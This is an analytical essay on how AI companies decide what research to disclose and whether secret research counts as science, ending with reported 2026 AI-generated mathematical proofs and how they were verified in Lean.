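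In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Zhisuan is defunct, according to Ding's lawyers, so the case offers little evidence of how much the files would have helped a competitor that lacked Google's engineers.

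A rival can also learn from a company's model without inside access. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 to make Alpaca. They spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and less than $100 training one of Meta's models on them. In a small blind comparison, people preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. Distillation copies a model's behavior but doesn't reveal how the original developer produced it, so the copier still doesn't know how to make the next model.

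But outputs can reveal some facts about a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20 and learned the exact width of both networks. Developers therefore limit what customers can see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Developers' terms of service usually forbid distillation, but trade-secret law may offer little protection against it, since the law permits reverse engineering. According to The Next Web, the White House has accused China of distilling models on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

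Competitors can also discover an unpublished method independently. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, but DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model about ten weeks after o1's release and released R1 after four months. OpenAI's Mark Chen acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, while DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. If Chen was right, the rediscovery time (how long others need to find an unpublished result themselves) was only a few months from o1's release. The release may have shortened that time by showing that the approach worked.

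### Why companies publish anyway

If rivals are likely to find a method within months, a company that publishes it gives up only those months of lead. The company may get enough in return to make publishing worthwhile.

Publishing helps a company hire, because researchers want credit for their results. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers made to biologists who had several, and found that employers who let them publish paid roughly 25 percent less. Apple, which had been unusually secretive, announced in 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. In a private email in January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be fine not to share the science as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

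Papers also build a company's reputation with investors and customers, who can't inspect its know-how directly. A strong paper is evidence that the company's people can do more than the paper describes. Publishing a method also generally stops anyone else from patenting it later.

Publication may also help a company use other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognize a valuable outside discovery, understand it and use it. It gets much of that knowledge by doing research. This is a reason to do research but not to publish it, since a company could learn just as much from secret experiments. *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1990), comes closer to explaining publication. It describes basic research as a ticket of admission to an information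 network. Researchers with something to contribute hear about other people's results earlier and in more detail than a paper would give them.

Other companies publish to set a standard. Outside developers who build on a company's software or model find its faults, write tools for it and train future employees to use it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wanted a broad ecosystem to grow around Meta's Llama models and did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way it had depended on Apple's rules for mobile apps.

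Openness can also undercut a rival's sales. Zuckerberg noted in the same essay that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. Meta sells advertising, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue, while a free model makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge for theirs. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing have a similar incentive to give models away, because customers who get a model for free still need hardware to run it.

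These motives lead companies to share different things. Publishing a clever idea attracts researchers, and releasing model weights attracts outside developers. None of the motives gives a company much reason to publish its data mixture, because doing so would help competitors a great deal and earn the company's researchers comparatively little credit.

### From OpenAI's promise to DeepMind's embargo

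OpenAI's public commitment to openness had fewer reservations than Sutskever's email. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, as a nonprofit with no product to protect, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

Google was publishing freely too. In June 2017 eight of its researchers described the transformer, the neural network design behind most of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. A year later OpenAI used it in its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model. Google obtained a US patent on the design in 2019, but other companies still built products on it. All eight researchers eventually left, most to start companies and one to join OpenAI, and took their expertise with them.

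OpenAI's commitment to publishing weakened as its models improved. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, but it did not mention competition as a reason. *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The report still included extensive test results and showed that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

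Sutskever told *The Verge* that month that safety was not yet as prominent a reason for withholding information as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so openly in its early years. His comments are unusually direct evidence from an insider, and they suggest that OpenAI would have withheld much the same information even if GPT-4 had posed no danger.

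Google began restricting publication at about the same time. According to *The Washington Post*, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in February 2023 that they would publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, which by then did most of Google's AI research. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a tougher approval process. One said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

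The researchers also said that the company had blocked particular papers. One reportedly made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and another described weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Blocking an unflattering comparison does not protect know-how, but it fits Bright and Heesen's observation that companies also withhold findings that would make them look bad.

Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider research community. It added that it publishes hundreds of papers a year. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said it routinely publishes such papers after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can publish hundreds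 of papers while holding back the few that competitors most want to read.

Economists have found a similar pattern outside AI. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015 produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. Before 2022, rivals could do little with Google's papers on language models to hurt its search business. ChatGPT then showed that they could use such papers to build a competing product.

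### How much companies disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the amount of computation in its final training run. The index team asked 23 companies for reports. Seven of the 13 scored companies prepared their own, and the team compiled the other six from public information. The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

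The fall since 2024 partly reflects changes in the test. The team replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others, so a company could lose points without hiding anything new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before, and that companies that wrote their own reports tended to score higher. The index also scores one flagship model per company, and that model can change between editions. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points. The 2024 edition assessed its open-weight model Mistral 7B, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the 2025 edition assessed Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released.

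Some of the retreat was real, however. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. It had published long papers about earlier Llama models but released Llama 4 in April 2025 without one. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

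The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computation, and how people use their models and with what effects. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on a group of indicators that includes basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

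The index is a poor measure of how much capabilities research a company shares, because it was designed mainly to help hold companies accountable. Only three of the 100 indicators cover training methods directly. Many others concern working conditions, privacy, usage rules or harm to the public, and a company could improve on those without telling a competitor anything useful. IBM discloses nearly everything on the list and has stayed in business, but it sells mainly to other businesses, which may value transparency more than consumers do, and it isn't racing to build the most capable model.

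Stanford HAI measured disclosure differently, using Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models, which included 95 for 2025. Developers released 80 of these without their training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 models, was access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers.

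This change is partly due to who builds the models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 and universities on their own produced one, so almost all came from organizations that sell products. The same report finds that the total number of AI publications continued to grow. Someone who only counted papers would conclude that the field was becoming more open, even as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models.

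### DeepSeek and the other open developers

DeepSeek scored only 32 on the transparency index, yet it has published more about its methods than most of its larger rivals. Its December 2024 report on V3 described the model's architecture, how DeepSeek trained it with low-precision arithmetic to save computation, and how many hours of chip time the final training took. A month later it released R1's weights under a license that allows commercial use and distillation. In February 2025 it published five pieces of the software it used to train and run its models, one a day.

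The low score is consistent with the detailed papers. DeepSeek said little about its training data, who uses its models, or what happens when somebody misuses them, and those subjects account for many of the points. It also withheld the data and the complete training code for R1. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing parts. DeepSeek had shared enough for others to understand and try its method, but not enough to repeat its work exactly.

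In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet *36Kr*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for publishing. He thought that a closed model gave only a temporary advantage when technology was changing quickly, and that the company's lasting asset was its team and what they had learned. The company therefore lost little by publishing. Engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work, and openness earned the company respect and helped it attract people. These reasons are mostly about recruitment and reputation. They also depend on Collins's point about lasers, because publishing its recipes does a company little harm if rivals still need its people to keep up.

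Liang's reasons would apply less to a company with a clear lead that needed revenue from its models. Developers that open their models have mostly been behind the leaders or made their money elsewhere. Some have become more selective as their models improved or their plans changed. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models with open weights, but in September 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety.

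OpenAI, by contrast, became more open. After R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August 2025 it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By then developers could choose among capable free models from China, so OpenAI had less to lose by offering its own. It kept the training data and recipe secret.

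## What separates science from business intelligence

In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, quarreled with Elon Musk over whether unpublished research is science. Musk had just raised $6 billion for xAI and was recruiting researchers. Gizmodo (2024) reports that on May 27 LeCun posted a list of reasons not to work for Musk. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years, and LeCun pointed to more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*, LeCun wrote the next day that unpublished work is "definitely not science", and Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said.

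LeCun defended himself in a longer post that included the line "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science." He argued that research has to be correct and reproducible, and that people who never publish may be using a flawed method. He added that nobody would build on their work, so they would die forgotten, though possibly rich. After more objections, he made the milder claim that science progresses when people verify, reproduce and improve one another's ideas, so unpublished research will probably have no impact (Wall Street Journal, republished by EMEA Tribune, 2024).

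LeCun had claimed that secret research isn't science, is less reliable, and has little influence. The last claim is the easiest to dispute, because a secret method can change the world through the products it makes possible. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought it absurd to suggest that people would forget Musk's electric cars and reusable rockets. He also thought LeCun had confused discovery with publication, and noted that companies do a lot of science. Marcus further objected that much published work is bad science, but this doesn't refute LeCun, who had said that research must be published to count as science, not that all published research counts.

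### Method, content and purpose

Neither publication nor a sound method makes research scientific. An online shop can show one version of a page to a random half of its visitors and another version to the rest, then compare sales. Clinical trials have the same basic design, yet few people would call the shop's finding science. A sound method distinguishes careful work from careless work, and companies can be careful. Truth doesn't separate science from business intelligence either, since a leaked memo about a competitor's launch date may be accurate.

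The distinction between general regularities and facts about particular companies only partly separates science from business intelligence. An equation that predicts how language models improve with more computing power sounds like science, while the date of a competitor's next training run sounds like business intelligence. But scientists also publish many particular facts, such as the genome of one species or the date of one volcanic eruption, and companies can discover general regularities and keep them secret.

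Purpose alone doesn't separate science from business intelligence, though it seems more promising because scientists want to understand the world and companies want to make money. Louis Pasteur began studying fermentation partly to help a distiller in Lille. The people on one project may also have different purposes. An AI researcher may want to know how neural networks learn while her employer wants a cheaper model, and both get what they want from the same experiment. A company can also describe its purpose however it likes. Musk's job advertisement asked for people who believed in xAI's "mission of understanding the universe" (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and if purpose were enough, xAI could keep every result secret and still be doing science.

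In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) reviewed several such criteria, including how general, abstract or practical the knowledge is and who pays for the research, and found them all deficient.

### Disclosure and reward

In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), Dasgupta and David argued that science and technology are two social institutions with different rules about disclosure. In their account, the two differ in their goals and rewards but need not differ in their methods or in the knowledge they produce. Scientists add to a public stock of knowledge and earn credit for being first, while technologists earn money from knowledge, which usually requires them to control who can use it.

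The economics of knowledge explains why these goals conflict. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who lights a candle from his "receives light without darkening me". Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, but the advantage it gives over competitors shrinks as more of them learn it. If only one company knows how to halve its training costs, it can undercut everyone else. Once ten companies know, the idea is still just as useful for training models, but it is no longer business intelligence because none of them can use it to undercut the other nine.

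Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, applied the distinction to some surprising cases. A secret military laboratory belongs to technology even though the public pays for it. So do some medieval Indian philosophers, who tended to share less because they had to attract patrons and pupils to support themselves. They treated logic as a private asset, even though it is about as abstract and general as knowledge can be, and important systems of logic were mostly lost when the scholars who knew them died.

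The economists thought society was better off with both science and technology as institutions, partly because each favors different projects and either alone would neglect some useful research. They also suit different risks. A scientist's salary protects her if a long investigation fails, while an inventor who keeps the profits has a stronger incentive to work hard. Some knowledge is so hard to profit from that hardly anyone would pursue it without public money or credit.

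Barba Navaretti and colleagues admitted that the contrast was a caricature. It is also easier to apply to institutions than to individual results. Google's researchers worked for a company that belonged mainly to technology, but they published the transformer design as scientists would. Universities can be just as hard to classify. Zuckerman's *Intellectual Property and Diverse Rights of Ownership in Science* (1988) described how universities, businesses and governments made overlapping claims to the same research, and how these claims had caused conflict and restricted communication.

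The British physicist John Ziman gave disclosure a more central role. In *Public Knowledge* (1968) he argued that science aims at a consensus of rational opinion over the widest possible field. A discovery that stays in a drawer can't contribute to that consensus, however good it is. He later contrasted academic research with industrial research, which he thought broke Merton's norms at almost every point. Ratio Juris' *Post-Academic Science* (2009) quotes his list of five features:

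- **Proprietary:** the company owns the results and may not publish them.
- **Local:** researchers work on particular technical problems and not on general understanding.
- **Authoritarian:** managers decide what researchers do.
- **Commissioned:** the work has to achieve a practical goal.
- **Expert:** the company employs researchers to solve problems, not for their personal creativity.

The initials spell PLACE, while those of the academic norms spell CUDOS. Ziman's joke was that good academic scientists earn kudos and good industrial scientists earn a place. But the five features don't always occur together. For example, a developer that works out how all large language models improve with scale has a result that is proprietary but not local. According to Metapsychology's *Real Science*, Ziman thought that scientists sponsored by government departments and nongovernmental organizations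 were no better off than industrial scientists.

### Bright and Heesen's argument

Bright and Heesen give the most direct philosophical defense of something like LeCun's first claim. They begin with two researchers deciding how strong the evidence must be before they accept a hypothesis. An academic weighs the harm that each kind of mistake could cause, while a commercial researcher picks whichever threshold suits her company. Bright and Heesen want to explain why only the academic seems to be doing proper science.

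They first consider the view that "scientific" is just a word of praise for research that succeeds in producing knowledge, and reject it for three reasons. First, it excludes too much. Newton's physics is still science although a better theory has replaced it, and so is an experiment that finds no evidence for its hypothesis. If only successful work counted, there could be no scientific errors. Second, it includes too much. People who look around a room usually form correct beliefs about the colors of the objects, but this isn't scientific knowledge. Third, it makes the word useless in an argument. Freudian psychologists think their work is good, so a critic who calls it unscientific, and means only that it is bad, gives them no new reason to change their minds.

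Bright and Heesen conclude that science is a social activity in which people can take part well or badly. The norm that unites scientists should therefore be one that they widely accept but that doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Merton's four norms are obvious candidates because scientists in many fields support them, whereas a rule about statistical thresholds may apply in only one field.

They choose the sharing norm from the four partly because it identifies who is taking part in science. People join the shared activity by submitting their work to other scientists and taking the response seriously. This sensibly excludes alchemists, who kept secret journals, and cranks, who share their theories eagerly but ignore all criticism. It also makes science a very broad category, since a historian who publishes her work and answers her critics counts as a scientist.

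On Bright and Heesen's account, a claim is more scientific the more freely other researchers can examine and use it. The account has to allow for degrees because much research is neither wholly open nor wholly secret. Companies fund university projects, for example, and universities sell licenses to their discoveries.

They acknowledge that their other reason, which they call the most important, was that they wanted to criticize commercial research and the sharing norm let them do it. They don't claim to have proved that this norm is the only correct criterion, and they accept that another might work as well for a different purpose.

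Choosing a definition to serve a purpose isn't necessarily a mistake, but it limits what the definition can prove. If "scientific" means "shared", then calling a secretive company's research unscientific only tells the company that its research is secret, which it already knows. This resembles the third objection to treating "scientific" as praise, except that a company can't easily deny that it hasn't published, whereas Freudians can deny that their work is bad. The label is therefore useful against a company that wants the authority of science without the scrutiny, which is what Bright and Heesen accuse industry of.

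Their evidence against commercial research also applies better to some AI secrets than to others. They describe tobacco and drug companies that misled the public by publishing favorable findings and hiding unfavorable ones. An AI company would do something similar if it published only the safety tests its model passed. A company that keeps a cheaper training method secret breaks the same norm, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

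### Hard cases

Henry Cavendish's work on electrical force met every criterion for science except disclosure. In the early 1770s he tested how the force weakens with distance. He connected a metal globe to a hollow conducting shell around it, electrified the shell, broke the connection, removed the shell, and looked for charge on the globe. If the force falls with the square of the distance, the globe should have no charge, and he found none. He calculated that the exponent could differ from 2 by no more than one part in 50. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law in 1785, and it bears his name. Cavendish's experiments remained largely unknown until James Clerk Maxwell published them in 1879.

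Cavendish had an excellent method, a general result and no commercial purpose. His work still wasn't scientific by Bright and Heesen's criterion until a century later, although the experiment hadn't changed. This is less strange if "scientific" describes his relationship with other scientists rather than the quality of his work. His notes weren't business intelligence either, because he gained nothing from Coulomb's ignorance, so work can be secret without being either science or business intelligence.

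William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness in Dublin, had to judge barley and beer from small samples, but the statistical methods of the time needed large ones. He worked out how far the average of a small sample is likely to stray from the true average, and Guinness let him publish the result in 1908 under the name "Student". Statisticians still use Student's *t*-test. To check his theory, Gosset wrote published measurements of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffled them and divided them into 750 samples of four. Because he used these measurements rather than the brewery's data, other statisticians could examine his work without learning anything about Guinness's beer.

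Gosset's paper is clearly science if the test is disclosure, though it would be business research if the test were purpose. The pseudonym hid the fact that Guinness found statistics useful enough to employ people like him. Competing brewers could read the formula without knowing that a brewery was using it. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, analyze this kind of conflict, in which scientists want to publish and their employer worries about losing an advantage. Guinness and Gosset resolved it by publishing the method and concealing that the company used it.

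Classified research is a harder case, because experts can scrutinize it while it is still secret. During the Second World War, statisticians at Columbia University looked for ways to test munitions while using up fewer of them. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a member of the group, showed that inspectors could test items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. This often took about half as many tests as choosing the sample size in advance. The military kept the method secret until 1945. George Barnard had independently developed a similar method in Britain. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's.

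Wald's mathematics was as sound in 1943 as in 1945, and some of the best statisticians in America could check it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues would still class it as technology while it was secret, as they would class the British government's secret invention of public-key cryptography. Bright and Heesen's view that work can be more or less scientific seems to fit better, because Wald shared his work first with a small community that could criticize it and then with a much larger one.

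AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, shows that there can be many degrees of openness. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code, which the journal normally expects. They provided a written outline of the algorithm and a free website that allowed researchers a limited number of predictions each day. The website did not let researchers test most potential drugs, which Isomorphic was using the system to design. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest, and one of the paper's reviewers said he had asked for the code and not received it.

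Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and gave academics access to the weights for noncommercial use. By then, competitors had already used the published description to build similar systems, but scientists had not been able to test the original properly. Even after the release, the work did not fully satisfy the sharing norm, because companies still couldn't use it freely. Acceptance by a leading journal's editors and reviewers doesn't show how much of the work behind a paper is available.

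### Whether secret research can be good science

Someone who agrees with Marcus could reply to LeCun that secret research can be science, but that nobody can yet know whether it is good science. This reply explains why Cavendish's experiments seem scientific, and it preserves LeCun's point about reliability. David similarly writes that when researchers won't disclose their methods, other people find the results less dependable and treat them more like magic tricks than contributions to knowledge.

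The reply is right about outsiders, but people inside a company may know a great deal. If a new method halves the cost of training, the company will see the saving in its computing bills. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that a business doesn't much care whether its competitors have checked a discovery, as long as the discovery makes money.

Insiders can still make expensive mistakes. A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In 2020 OpenAI published one and concluded that developers with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on about 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind reported that both should instead grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, it trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model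 Gopher. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computing power as Gopher but was trained on over four times as much text, and it did better on most tests.

Then in 2024 the research organization Epoch AI found errors in DeepMind's paper. DeepMind had estimated the law in three ways, and one estimate fit the data badly and had margins of error that were far too narrow. Epoch calculated that such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Because DeepMind hadn't released its data, Epoch reconstructed them from a graph. The corrected estimate agreed with DeepMind's other two, so the paper's main conclusion still held.

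OpenAI and DeepMind employed capable researchers who had a strong incentive to get the scaling law right, since a mistake could waste millions of dollars. Outsiders still found problems that they had missed. The companies might have found them eventually, because a bad scaling law produces disappointing models. But if a safety test fails to detect that a model will help with a cyberattack, the developer may suffer no harm until somebody carries one out, and it can sell the model in the meantime. Outside scrutiny is therefore most valuable where an error would benefit the company or do it no harm.

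Bright and Heesen could accept all of this and still deny that secret research is science. They would be using "science" to mean taking part in a shared activity, while Marcus uses it to mean a kind of investigation that a person can carry out alone. Both sides can agree about what Cavendish did and how much outsiders should trust a company's unpublished claims, so their remaining disagreement is mainly about what "science" means.

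### Six kinds of AI information

The table below applies the criteria to six things a frontier developer might know. It leaves out method and purpose because they don't separate the items. A developer can establish any of the six with care and may want all of them to build better products.

| Item | Is it general? | What outsiders need to check it | What advantage it gives | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
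| An architecture (the design of a neural network) | Yes, if it works for many models | A full description | A better model for the same money | Science if shared, business intelligence if secret |
| A scaling law | Yes | The equation and the training results behind it | Better decisions about how to spend computing power | Science if shared, business intelligence if secret |
| A data mixture | Partly, since the best mixture may vary between models | The proportions and the data | Months of experiments saved | Usually business intelligence |
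| A loss curve (a model's prediction error over the course of training) | No, it describes one run | The data and settings needed to repeat the run | A view of how far a developer has come | Scientific evidence with those details, mostly business intelligence without them |
| A safety test result | Usually not, it describes one model | The test and access to the model | A view of the model's abilities and weaknesses | Scientific evidence if others can repeat the test |
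| A rival's training schedule (when it will train its next model) | No | Confirmation from the rival | A chance to release a competing model first | Business intelligence |

Only the last item is business intelligence by every reasonable criterion. Whether the others are depends on how much the developer shares and on who is looking at them.

Suppose a developer trains ten small models and finds that their final losses fall on a smooth curve. It extends the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model, trains that model, and gets almost exactly the predicted loss. Researchers who study neural networks could use this result as evidence for a scaling law, and competitors could use it to tell how good the developer's next product will be. While the result is secret, it is business intelligence, but judged by its method and content it is also science. On Bright and Heesen's account, sharing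 more of the result makes it more scientific and reduces its value as business intelligence.

OpenAI tried to share the science without the business intelligence when it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models. Its graph showed the computing power used to train each model only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so competitors couldn't tell how much OpenAI had used. Readers learned that such predictions were possible, which was the more scientific part of the finding, but they couldn't repeat the experiment to check the result.

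### Whether unscientific work should be published

An argument from "this research is unscientific" to "the company should publish it" needs a further premise, such as that all research ought to be scientific. Bright and Heesen, who want companies to share more, would accept a premise of this kind. But it is a claim about what companies owe other people, and it doesn't follow from a definition of science. LeCun could be right about what "science" means, and Musk could still be entitled to keep xAI's methods secret.

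Under the sharing norm, a drug company's unpublished trial results are as unscientific as its sales forecast. Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of many drug trials on a public website, partly because patients and doctors can come to harm if they see only the favorable ones. Patients have no similar need to see the sales forecast. An AI developer's safety tests resemble the trial results because people outside the company bear much of the risk if the tests are wrong. The case for publishing a cheaper training method has to be different, because the public may be worse off if more people can use it.

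## Mathematical results from an unreleased AI model

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Other researchers could examine and build on the results, as the sharing norm requires, but could not examine the model itself.

### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman solved one in 2002 and 2003. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a second, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The question was whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a case in which it doesn't. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and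 creates a vortex that shrinks as its speed grows without limit.

OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and described it only as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship product. In the successful attempt, roughly 10,000 AI agents running on the model worked together and produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. OpenAI published the written proof and the Lean version, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

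Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published an open letter warning that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned" (The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). On September 21, OpenAI announced an advisory group of nine leading mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026), OpenAI does not pay the members, who can publish unsolicited advice but do not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress.

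On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. It disclosed having given the model about 4,000 problems, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 results, Hindustan Times reported. It also estimated the computing power used and said it had put about 300 of the main results into Lean. It did not release the model's name or prompts. The advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose both, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI soon retracted three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others.

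OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a thin needle needs to turn, to any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof of this result to a committee of five physicists, led by Nobel laureate David Gross, and the committee kept it secret for about a month.

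On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points whose "real part" is exactly 1/2. If true, it would reveal a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. An early draft had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he said he wanted to avoid publishing a "massive unreadable travesty of slop" (TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*).

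### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A Lean proof states a theorem precisely and derives it from basic axioms in steps small enough for a computer to check. A short program called the kernel checks these steps and needs no information about who or what wrote the proof. The kernel might contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

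A valid proof can still establish the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove a statement about all whole numbers but mistakenly writes code about whole numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so any statement about all of them is true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. People therefore have to check the statement as well as the steps.

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, and the wider Lean community certified his proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

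1. The library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Experts had examined it long before the proof appeared.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had done this and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step is valid. Several checkers, including some from third parties, accepted the proof.

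Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a record of his own checks. He found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added a hidden assumption, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

A Lean check covers the code, not any accompanying paper. On October 6 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has checked only one of the proofs. Mathematicians who want to learn the method would naturally read the written proof, which they have to check themselves.

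The table shows how far outsiders had confirmed each result by late November 2026.

| Result | Independent confirmation | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Substantial: Hansen thinks the Lean code proves the theorem | Whether the written proof is correct |
| The 722 October manuscripts | Uneven, with three papers retracted | Most of the papers, and whether the Lean versions match them |
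| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis | None reported | Both results |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | The committee accepted the Lean proof | Whether it meets the prize's definition of existence |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by the Lean and Mathlib communities and by Sutherland | A readable explanation |

The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. The listing does not indicate doubt about the proof, because the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

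The Riemann proof also confirms one of the results OpenAI claimed in October. OpenAI's model had reportedly proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which follows if every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. OpenAI's own argument for this weaker result could still be wrong.

### Keeping a proof secret in order to check it

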